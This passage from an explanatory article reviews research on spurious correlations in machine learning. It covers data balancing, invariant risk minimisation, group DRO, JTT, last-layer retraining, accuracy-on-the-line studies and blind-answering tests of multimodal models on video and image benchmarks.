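| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still label all four phrases correctly by memorising pairs of words. It will then wrongly label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it can only guess the label for "good" alone.

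The obvious next step is to balance pairs of words too. Schwartz and Stanovsky show the result with the XOR function, which gives 1 only when two binary digits differ. Its four training examples are also balanced for single digits:

| Input | Correct label | Label of the example added to balance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

Balancing the pairs requires adding a second copy of every input with the opposite label. Each input then has each label half the time, so no model can learn to predict the label from the data. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text has the same effect on a collection of texts.

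The two examples have the same structure. If "very" and "good" are 0, and "not" and "bad" are 1, a phrase is negative exactly when its two digits differ. Memorising the pairs is the whole task in the second example but a mistake in the first, because English speakers know how "not" works and expect a model to apply it to longer phrases. As with Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, counting features and labels can't distinguish the two cases.

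Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise. They leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the spurious correlations while leaving models enough to learn from. Their argument therefore rules out balancing everything, but not balancing features chosen for a good reason.

### When a default is useful

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models should keep some of these correlations as default knowledge. People leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a listener has to fill in the most likely context. When they wrote in 2022, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. In a conversation about 2019 it was Donald Trump, and in one about the first season of the television series *The West Wing* it was Josiah Bartlet. A model with no learned default would have no basis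 for an answer when the question came without context.

But a default is useful only when the input doesn't determine the answer. If someone asks about the colour of a banana in a black-and-white photograph, "yellow" is a reasonable guess. If a colour photograph shows a green banana, a model that still answers "yellow" is ignoring the evidence. A dataset in which every banana is yellow can't distinguish a model that uses "yellow" only as a default from one that always ignores the image.

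The default also has to be correct where people use the model. "Biden" stopped being the right answer in January 2025, and the frequency of "tennis" in VQA depended on which photographs and questions its makers collected. The link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI is useless as a default because it reflects no fact about cats.

Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to decline to answer or ask for more information when the input doesn't settle the question. They gave a language model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods of explaining its answer each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky also don't want models to rely on social stereotypes, such as links between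 professions and gender, because doing so can harm people.

### Adding a second hospital

Medical data are a harder case, because a hospital's disease rate is real and could be a reasonable default. In MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays, 6.8% of the images are labeled "pneumonia", about five times the 1.3% in another collection, NIH. If a model trained on both collections uses this difference, it may be more accurate on average, but it is more likely to miss sick patients at the hospital where the disease is rare.

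Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this problem with four X-ray collections and nine labels. They trained a network on one collection and measured its accuracy separately on healthy and sick patients from that collection and a second one. Then they added training data from the second collection. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of these four accuracies, fell in 47 of the 108 settings (about 43%), even though the added data came from one of the two sources in the test.

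A network trained to identify an X-ray's source could distinguish two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 by 8 pixels of the image. Networks trained to detect disease also encoded the source, even for collections they had never seen. In 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell, the network became more accurate on patients who would be classified correctly by a guess based on the source, and less accurate on the others. This is good evidence that the networks were using the source to predict disease.

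The researchers then balanced the data by removing images, mostly of healthy patients, until the disease was equally common in both collections. In 45 of the 47 settings, this gave better results than combining the data without balancing, but only 33 of those 45 did better than training on a single collection. Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where adding data had not caused harm, probably because it discarded useful data.

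Compton and colleagues did not use worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, and their results were poor overall, with a median worst-group accuracy of only 16% for pneumonia. Better training might change how often adding a second hospital's data does harm. But their study does show that collecting data from more places can create a spurious correlation that neither dataset contained by itself.

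### Deciding what to balance

Compton and colleagues could balance the data because they knew which collection each X-ray came from and had decided that this shouldn't affect a diagnosis. Someone forecasting how many patients each hospital will treat would find the difference in disease rates useful, and balancing would remove it.

Some methods now look for groups automatically. *SAGE* (2026) sorts training images into clusters and uses a generative model to produce more images for the parts of the data with too few examples. Without group labels, it reaches a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues achieved about the same accuracy with known groups, although the training procedures differ.

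These results suggest that people don't have to label the spurious feature in every picture. But researchers had chosen the background as the spurious feature in Waterbirds and made it prominent, so clustering had a good chance of finding it. A fainter signal, such as the traces of resizing, might not form its own cluster. Clustering also can't determine whether a pattern is spurious, because that depends on what people want the model to do.

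## Does a different training method remove the problem on the same data?

Balancing changes the examples a model learns from. If the accuracy objective or the training algorithm causes the problem, some other training method should also produce a better model from the same examples. Researchers have tried many such methods, most of which use information that the inputs and labels don't contain.

### One classifier for every environment

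Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the accuracy objective. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the data come from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals, and that developers have recorded which environment each example came from. A spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass, should then vary between environments, while a core one stays the same.

They divide the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the method solves

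$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every environment } e.$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss. The condition requires a single classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features.

In their regression example, $X_1$ determines $Y$ apart from some noise, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$. Suppose the variance of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best weight for a rule that uses only $X_1$ is 1 in both environments. For a rule that uses only $X_2$, the best weight is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. The best weights also differ between environments for a rule that uses both variables. Apart from a rule that ignores both variables, only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone meets the condition.

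The condition is hard to enforce because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier as multiplication by 1 and add a penalty if a slightly different multiplier would lower the loss in any environment:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

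In Colored MNIST, the colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, while the digit's shape matches the label in 75% of both. A classifier that relies on colour and is always 85% confident is overconfident in the first set and underconfident in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. A classifier that relies on shape can be 75% confident in both sets without a penalty. Summed over the two sets, the colour classifier's log loss is 0.28 lower, and its penalty, the sum of the squared derivatives, is only 0.015. $\lambda$ must therefore be at least about 19 for the shape classifier to have the lower total of loss and weighted penalty.

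Arjovsky and colleagues' network trained with IRM scored 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set, while the one trained with ERM scored 87.4% and 17.1%. IRM therefore lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. This is good evidence that the objective matters, at least when the core feature is noisy and the most accurate rule for the training data uses colour.

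Their theoretical guarantee covers only linear models and requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation, though two environments were enough for Colored MNIST. They could not prove an equivalent result for non-linear models. They did not report a result for Waterbirds.

They also considered minimising the loss in the worst environment, but this doesn't solve the regression example because it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, and $X_2$ is the better predictor in every environment. Training for the worst case can remove a spurious correlation only if some part of the training data contradicts it.

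### Minimising the loss of the worst group

The minority groups are the part of the data that contradicts the correlation. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Someone has to record the group of every training example, which for Waterbirds means noting the background of each picture. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when the group's loss is high. It then scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

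Sagawa and colleagues found that changing the objective was not enough. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is close to optimal under both objectives. The results changed when they also stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

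| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

When a network can't fit every example, ERM leaves most of the errors in the rare groups, because errors there add little to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the worst group's loss instead. On CelebA, changing only the objective made no difference and restricting the network under ERM made the results worse, but doing both more than doubled worst-group accuracy. The objective and the algorithm therefore both contribute to the failure, and testing either one alone can be misleading.

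Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates more on the rare group. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

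After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM. Drawing examples from each group equally often reached 88.0%. Much of the gain therefore came from giving rare groups more influence. But on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues think equal sampling put too much emphasis on the rarest group there.

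### Upweighting the first model's mistakes

Recording the group of every training example is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first model's mistakes instead. It trains this model with ERM for a limited time and lists the training examples the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on all the data, repeating each listed example a fixed number of times. The method relies on the first model learning the spurious feature early, so that its mistakes are mainly examples where that feature does not match the label.

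On Waterbirds, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM in the same study. Its list of mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These made up 19.1% of the list, about 16 times their share of the training set. When the researchers replaced each listed picture with another from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the choice of individual pictures mattered little and the benefit came from changing the mix of groups.

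The second model needs no group labels for its training examples, but Liu and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose the settings. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, 119 validation pictures with group labels were enough to reach 86.9%, while half as many gave 76.0%.

### Retraining only the last layer

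The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, the features the network has learned. The last layer, which is usually linear, gives each feature a weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks with ERM, discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

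Retraining the last layer doesn't keep the data completely fixed, because the new layer learns from balanced examples. But the earlier layers have learned only from the skewed training set. If the method works, those layers must already represent the core feature, and the original last layer must have given it too little weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey to check more directly whether the networks had learned the core feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

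| Training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test pictures | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained on Waterbirds images in which no bird appeared against the wrong background. It misclassified most of the birds in its worst group on ordinary test pictures, but with the backgrounds removed it was almost as accurate as a network trained only on birds against grey (95.5%). It had features that could identify the birds, but the background overrode them on ordinary pictures.

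These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have learned useful features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten zero or one (the spurious feature) above a second picture (the core feature). When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a linear classifier could recover the core feature from the network's features with high accuracy when the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing.

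It could not do so when the second picture was a photograph of a car or a truck. Shah and colleagues had found that networks relied entirely on the digit in this combination. But when the digit matched the label only 95% or 99% of the time, even the difference between cars and trucks could be recovered almost as accurately as if the network had trained without the digits.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO teaches a network better features or only makes better use of the same ones. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, they retrained the last layer of networks trained with ERM and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1% for the ERM network and fell from 90.6% to 90.0% for the group DRO network.

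Izmailov and colleagues found much the same on five other datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. After last-layer retraining, no method designed for robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points. They conclude that these methods mostly reweight features and do not learn better ones. The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more than the training method. With a newer network called ConvNeXt, ERM followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% on Waterbirds.

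These results show that a network trained the standard way on these datasets usually learns the shape but gives the background too much weight in its final linear step. This fits the theory of Nagarajan and colleagues, which concerns a linear classifier that receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs. The results are also evidence against the idea that networks generally fail to learn a complex feature when a simpler one is available.

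### When training suppresses the core feature

Some theoretical work reaches the opposite conclusion. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent. It measures how far a unit has learned a feature by the inner product of the unit's weights with the feature's direction. This inner product grows rapidly for the spurious feature but changes little by comparison for the core feature. The spurious feature also suppresses the core one in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR proof.

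The theory and the experiments cover different conditions. The XOR proof starts from small random weights and assumes that exceptions become extremely rare, whereas the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet and 5% of their training pictures were exceptions. A new last layer can also give a large weight to a signal that was too faint to affect the original network's answers. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, retraining the last layer failed when there were no exceptions and the core feature was much more complex than the spurious one. Suppression seems most likely under those conditions.

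Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested correction methods under conditions closer to those of the theory. They trained networks from random weights, mostly on 800 images with eight in each minority group, then tried to correct the same networks with several methods, including last-layer retraining, group DRO and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

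CFKD changes each training image slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, then judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the network must have reacted to something irrelevant, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The table gives worst-group accuracy on five of the nine datasets. In the first four, only 2% of each class were exceptions to the correlation.

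| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; the hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

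Last-layer retraining did poorly on the first four tasks, but this doesn't prove that the core features were missing. Delzer and Bender had no held-out data to spare for these tasks, so they retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training images, and they say reusing these images probably made the method less effective. For the follicles, they had 372 images to retrain on, and the method gave the best result. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because they applied it to networks that had already learned the spurious feature.

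CFKD did best overall, but it also received the most guidance. Its teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, which stood in for an expert. Bender helped develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of it. On a second version of the tissue dataset, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Most of the validation sets had only two images from each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing settings reliably. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. On four of the nine datasets, the labels this produced were too poor to use.

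### Comparisons that disagree

On Waterbirds, where exceptions are less scarce, each method improves substantially on the ERM result in the same study.

| Method | Extra information | Worst-group accuracy | ERM in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Group of every training and validation example | 91.4% | 63.7% |
| JTT (Liu and colleagues) | Group of every validation example | 86.7% | 72.6% |
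| Last-layer retraining (Izmailov and colleagues) | Group-balanced held-out examples, used for training | 91.1% | 68.8% |

The ERM results differ by almost nine points between these three studies. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM, almost as high as JTT's score, by searching widely for good settings. A new method can therefore look much better than standard training partly because its developers tuned it more carefully. According to Bell and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly found in 2020 that ERM could be surprisingly robust with enough tuning in domain generalisation, where a model has to work on data from new sources.

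The choice of benchmark matters too, since a method that does well on Waterbirds may do badly on NICO++. To find out why, Bell and colleagues measured how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from a spurious correlation. They trained one model with ERM and another with extra weight on the rare groups, then compared the probabilities the two gave to the correct labels in the worst test group:

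$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{ERM model})}.$$

A high $K$ means discouraging the use of the spurious feature makes the worst group much easier. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The worst group in NICO++ therefore seems hard for some other reason, so a method that removes reliance on spurious features has no particular advantage there.

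Bell and colleagues also proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM should do worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark's results should agree most with those of other benchmarks that have a similar $K$. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, met none of the three, and MultiNLI failed the third. A high average over several benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for a method. Bell and colleagues advise developers to look at results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

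Their measure depends on how well reweighting works, which varies between datasets, but they got almost identical results when they used group DRO instead. Measuring $K$ also requires group labels.

### Two identical datasets with different right answers

Better tuning can't remove the need for extra information, because the same inputs and labels can come from two different tasks, where the core feature in one is the spurious feature in the other. Colored MNIST is an example if its two training sets are pooled, so that the colour matches the label 85% of the time.

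In the first task, the goal is to tell whether a digit is below five. The recorded label is wrong 25% of the time, and the digit's colour is then chosen to match the recorded label 85% of the time. Shape is the core feature and colour is spurious. In the second task, the goal is to tell whether the digit is red. The recorded label is wrong 15% of the time, and the digit's shape is then chosen to match the recorded label 75% of the time. Here colour is the core feature and shape is spurious.

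Label 1 means "below five" in the first task and "red" in the second. We assume that both labels are equally common and that all other details are random. The expected counts in 10,000 pictures are as follows.

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6,375 | 6,375 |
| Yes | No | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| No | Yes | 2,125 | 2,125 |
| No | No | 375 | 375 |

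The two datasets have the same distribution, so a method that receives only the pictures and labels has no way to treat them differently. If it learns to use colour, it will be right in the second task and wrong in the first, and the reverse is true if it learns to use shape. Collecting more pictures wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

ERM favours colour in both tasks, because when shape and colour disagree, the colour matches the label 65% of the time. JTT can reverse this choice. If its first model relies on colour, it will misclassify the 1,500 pictures whose colour doesn't match the label. Counting each of them about 5.7 times gives them the same total weight as the other 8,500. Colour then no longer predicts the label, but shape still matches it 75% of the time, so the second model will use shape. This solves the first task. In the second, the 1,500 pictures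 are the ones the clerk mislabelled, so giving them more weight makes the model ignore colour, the feature people wanted it to use.

Group labels remove the ambiguity because people must choose which feature to record. They would record colour in the first task and shape in the second, and group DRO would then discourage the model from using the recorded feature.

Environments can also help, but only if the core feature has the same relation to the label in all of them. If the two training sets are kept separate, IRM can learn to use shape, because colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. But if one clerk in the second task mislabelled 20% of the pictures and another mislabelled 10%, the data would again be identical to those of the first task, and IRM would learn to use shape even though colour is the core feature. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude this case by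 assuming that the average label for a given value of the core feature is the same in every environment.

Once developers have pooled the data, a random split can't recover the original environments. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary property could introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable one.

Some methods replace this information with an assumption about the features. JTT assumes that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one, and the margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues favour a feature that predicts every label equally well. These assumptions are reasonable for Waterbirds, where the background is easy to learn and the kind of bird fully determines the label. JTT's assumption fails in the colour task, where the easiest feature to learn is the right one.

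## Do higher test scores and larger models reduce the problem?

Most of these methods need information that developers don't have. The usual alternative is to train larger models on more data and aim for higher test scores. That could be enough if models that score higher on the usual test also do better on data from other sources.

### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that higher test scores and larger models reduce the problem comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on the training distribution and after a distribution shift. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models usually fell close to a straight line.

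The line appears on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so a small gain near 100% counts for as much as a larger gain near 50%. The relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}) + b,$$

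with a different slope $m$ and intercept $b$ for each pair of datasets. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected again in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected again in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
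| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues conclude that on these shifts, raising accuracy on the original distribution reliably raises it on the shifted one. But the models still did worse on the shifted data, often by a wide margin. The correlation was weakest for images from new wildlife cameras, the shift in the table most like the one Beery and colleagues studied.

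Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, such as Camelyon17, where a model has to detect tumours in tissue samples from an unseen hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. In another case of underspecification, models that were 95% accurate on samples from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation between accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one. Heavily altering the training images at random made the models' results at the new hospital more alike, but large differences remained.

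### Better scores, worse results

A wide spread means only that the usual test is uninformative. If models reach higher scores on that test by relying more on a spurious feature, their accuracy on out-of-distribution data should fall as those scores rise. Wenzel and colleagues looked for this pattern in a large study and never found it. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers missed this pattern in such studies because of the models they chose to compare.

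The researchers started with ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seeds. They retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, more passes tended to raise accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. Accuracies at the familiar hospitals were so close together that this pattern was sometimes visible only on enlarged plots.

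To get a wider range of models, they also trained 24 last layers at a time and penalised them for relying on the same features. If $h$ is the list of features that the fixed earlier layers extract from an image, and $g_i$ is the score that the $i$-th last layer gives to its answer, the penalty for that image is

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ shows which features the answer is most sensitive to. The dot product of two such gradients is large when two last layers depend on the same features in the same way, so the penalty pushes the layers to depend on features differently. The inverse pattern was obvious in these models, as accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the familiar ones up to a point and then fell.

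The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues followed the usual practice of plotting only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart. The points then formed a vertical line, as in the study by Wenzel and colleagues. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On one of these, Waterbirds, accuracy on the usual test and accuracy on the shifted test peaked at different points in training. A developer who picks models by their usual test score will therefore miss the most robust ones. Idrissi and colleagues had measured a similar loss of robustness when they selected models by average accuracy.

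Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mistakes in the training labels, together with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the label, can also be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error after a shift under these conditions. The result fits Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, in which the network became fragile only as it fitted the wrong labels.

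### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious features

Most of the lines remain intact despite these exceptions, but a model can rely on spurious features and still stay on the line if the shift weakens the correlations without reversing them. Intact lines therefore don't show that spurious features rarely matter in practice.

The earlier example with one core and two spurious features shows how. The table compares the accuracy of the core feature alone with that of the best rule for the training distribution, which uses all three features.

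| How often each spurious feature is right | Core feature alone | All three features |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (training distribution) | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| 68% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| 60% | 80.0% | 74.4% |
| 30% | 80.0% | 42.6% |

A benchmark with the 68% shift would rank the two rules in the same order as the original test. Researchers might conclude that the rule with higher accuracy on both is more robust, although it relies on features that would make it fail under a stronger shift.

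Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is the situation in most of the benchmarks used to study the problem. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed it. On many of these benchmarks, plain ERM also often gets the highest accuracy on the shifted data, which would be surprising if the shifts penalised reliance on spurious features.

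*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford HAI, which partly funded the research, calls a benchmark misspecified when a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the shifted data. To test for spurious features, the researchers recommend choosing datasets where accuracy on the original data doesn't closely track accuracy on the shifted data, and not averaging results across datasets. To build new datasets, they suggest looking for events that change a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic.

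This argument limits what the line can prove, but the line is still useful. There is good reason to choose the satellite model with the highest score today for use next year, because an ordinary change of year seems to reverse few correlations. Finding out whether a medical model relies on the lung or on the chest tube, however, requires a dataset that includes healthy patients with tubes or sick patients without them.

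### What an average can hide

Even a benchmark that shows the line may contain many examples on which better models do worse. Suppose a new model gains 10 points of accuracy on three quarters of the shifted images and loses 10 points on the rest. Its overall accuracy still rises by 5 points, which hides the loss.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a set $S$ of a chosen size that solves

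$$\min_{S}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}},\ \text{acc}_{S}\big),$$

where the correlation runs across models and both accuracies are on the probit scale. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent. They tested the chosen sets on models that they had not used in the search.

For the wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 across all the shifted images but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 of them, about 16%. The table gives the largest subset of each dataset that had a correlation below −0.3.

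| Data | Shifted examples | Largest set with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue samples, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
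| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search for the lowest correlation will tend to find a low one, so OODSelect's results need to be compared with controls. Random sets of the same sizes kept a strong positive correlation. Sets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just selecting hard examples. The chosen examples also had features in common. The bobcats in the chosen wildlife pictures were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out were mostly centred and in daylight, like the training pictures. Of the chosen chest X-rays, 68% had a finding in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all the shifted X-rays.

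None of this identifies the feature the better models were using. Wrong labels could also produce a negative correlation, because a more accurate model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. This seems less likely for the wildlife pictures, where the chosen examples look different from the others. The published version of the paper claims only that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of averaging. That caution is appropriate, because in the sketches the method could find only a small set with a negative correlation.

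### Answering without the video

The models in these studies are mostly image classifiers. Today's leading systems are far larger and were trained on much of the internet, so they might rely less on accidental clues. One way to check is to measure blind accuracy, the score a model gets when it answers questions about a picture or video without being given the picture or video.

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos.

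| | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40% to 60% of the questions. That is a little too high, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model can work out the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)c$, so

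$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - c}{1 - c}.$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gives 44%, 57% and 54% on the three benchmarks. These shares are still large, and newer models got higher blind scores than older ones from the same company. VideoMME's designers had tried to prevent this by removing questions that the best model of the time could answer without the video. As with the filtered language datasets that stronger models soon solved, this protected the benchmark only against the models that existed then.

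Zhang and colleagues also found that the accuracy models gained from seeing the video often stayed flat or fell as models improved. They take this as a sign that progress in understanding video has been slower than the scores suggest. But a question that a model already answers correctly without the video can't add to this gain, so the gain would tend to shrink even if the model had become better at understanding video.

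Tests that use still images give similar results. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Each model answered every question eight times without the image. Average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams.

Yuan and colleagues then removed the questions that the models could usually answer blind, along with those that were too easy or had faulty answers. On the remaining 7,262 questions, the average score of 27 models was 20.3% lower, but the models ranked almost exactly as they had on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.98). Blind answering seems to have inflated all the models' scores without changing their ranking much. Some of this agreement is due to overlap, though, because the remaining questions make up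 nearly a third of the full set.

### Knowledge is not an artifact

A high blind score shows that a benchmark fails to test what its designers intended, but not that the model has learned a meaningless correlation. One question in a video training set asks what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff. A model that answers "a rope" without watching the video has learned something true about climbing that would also be useful outside the benchmark.

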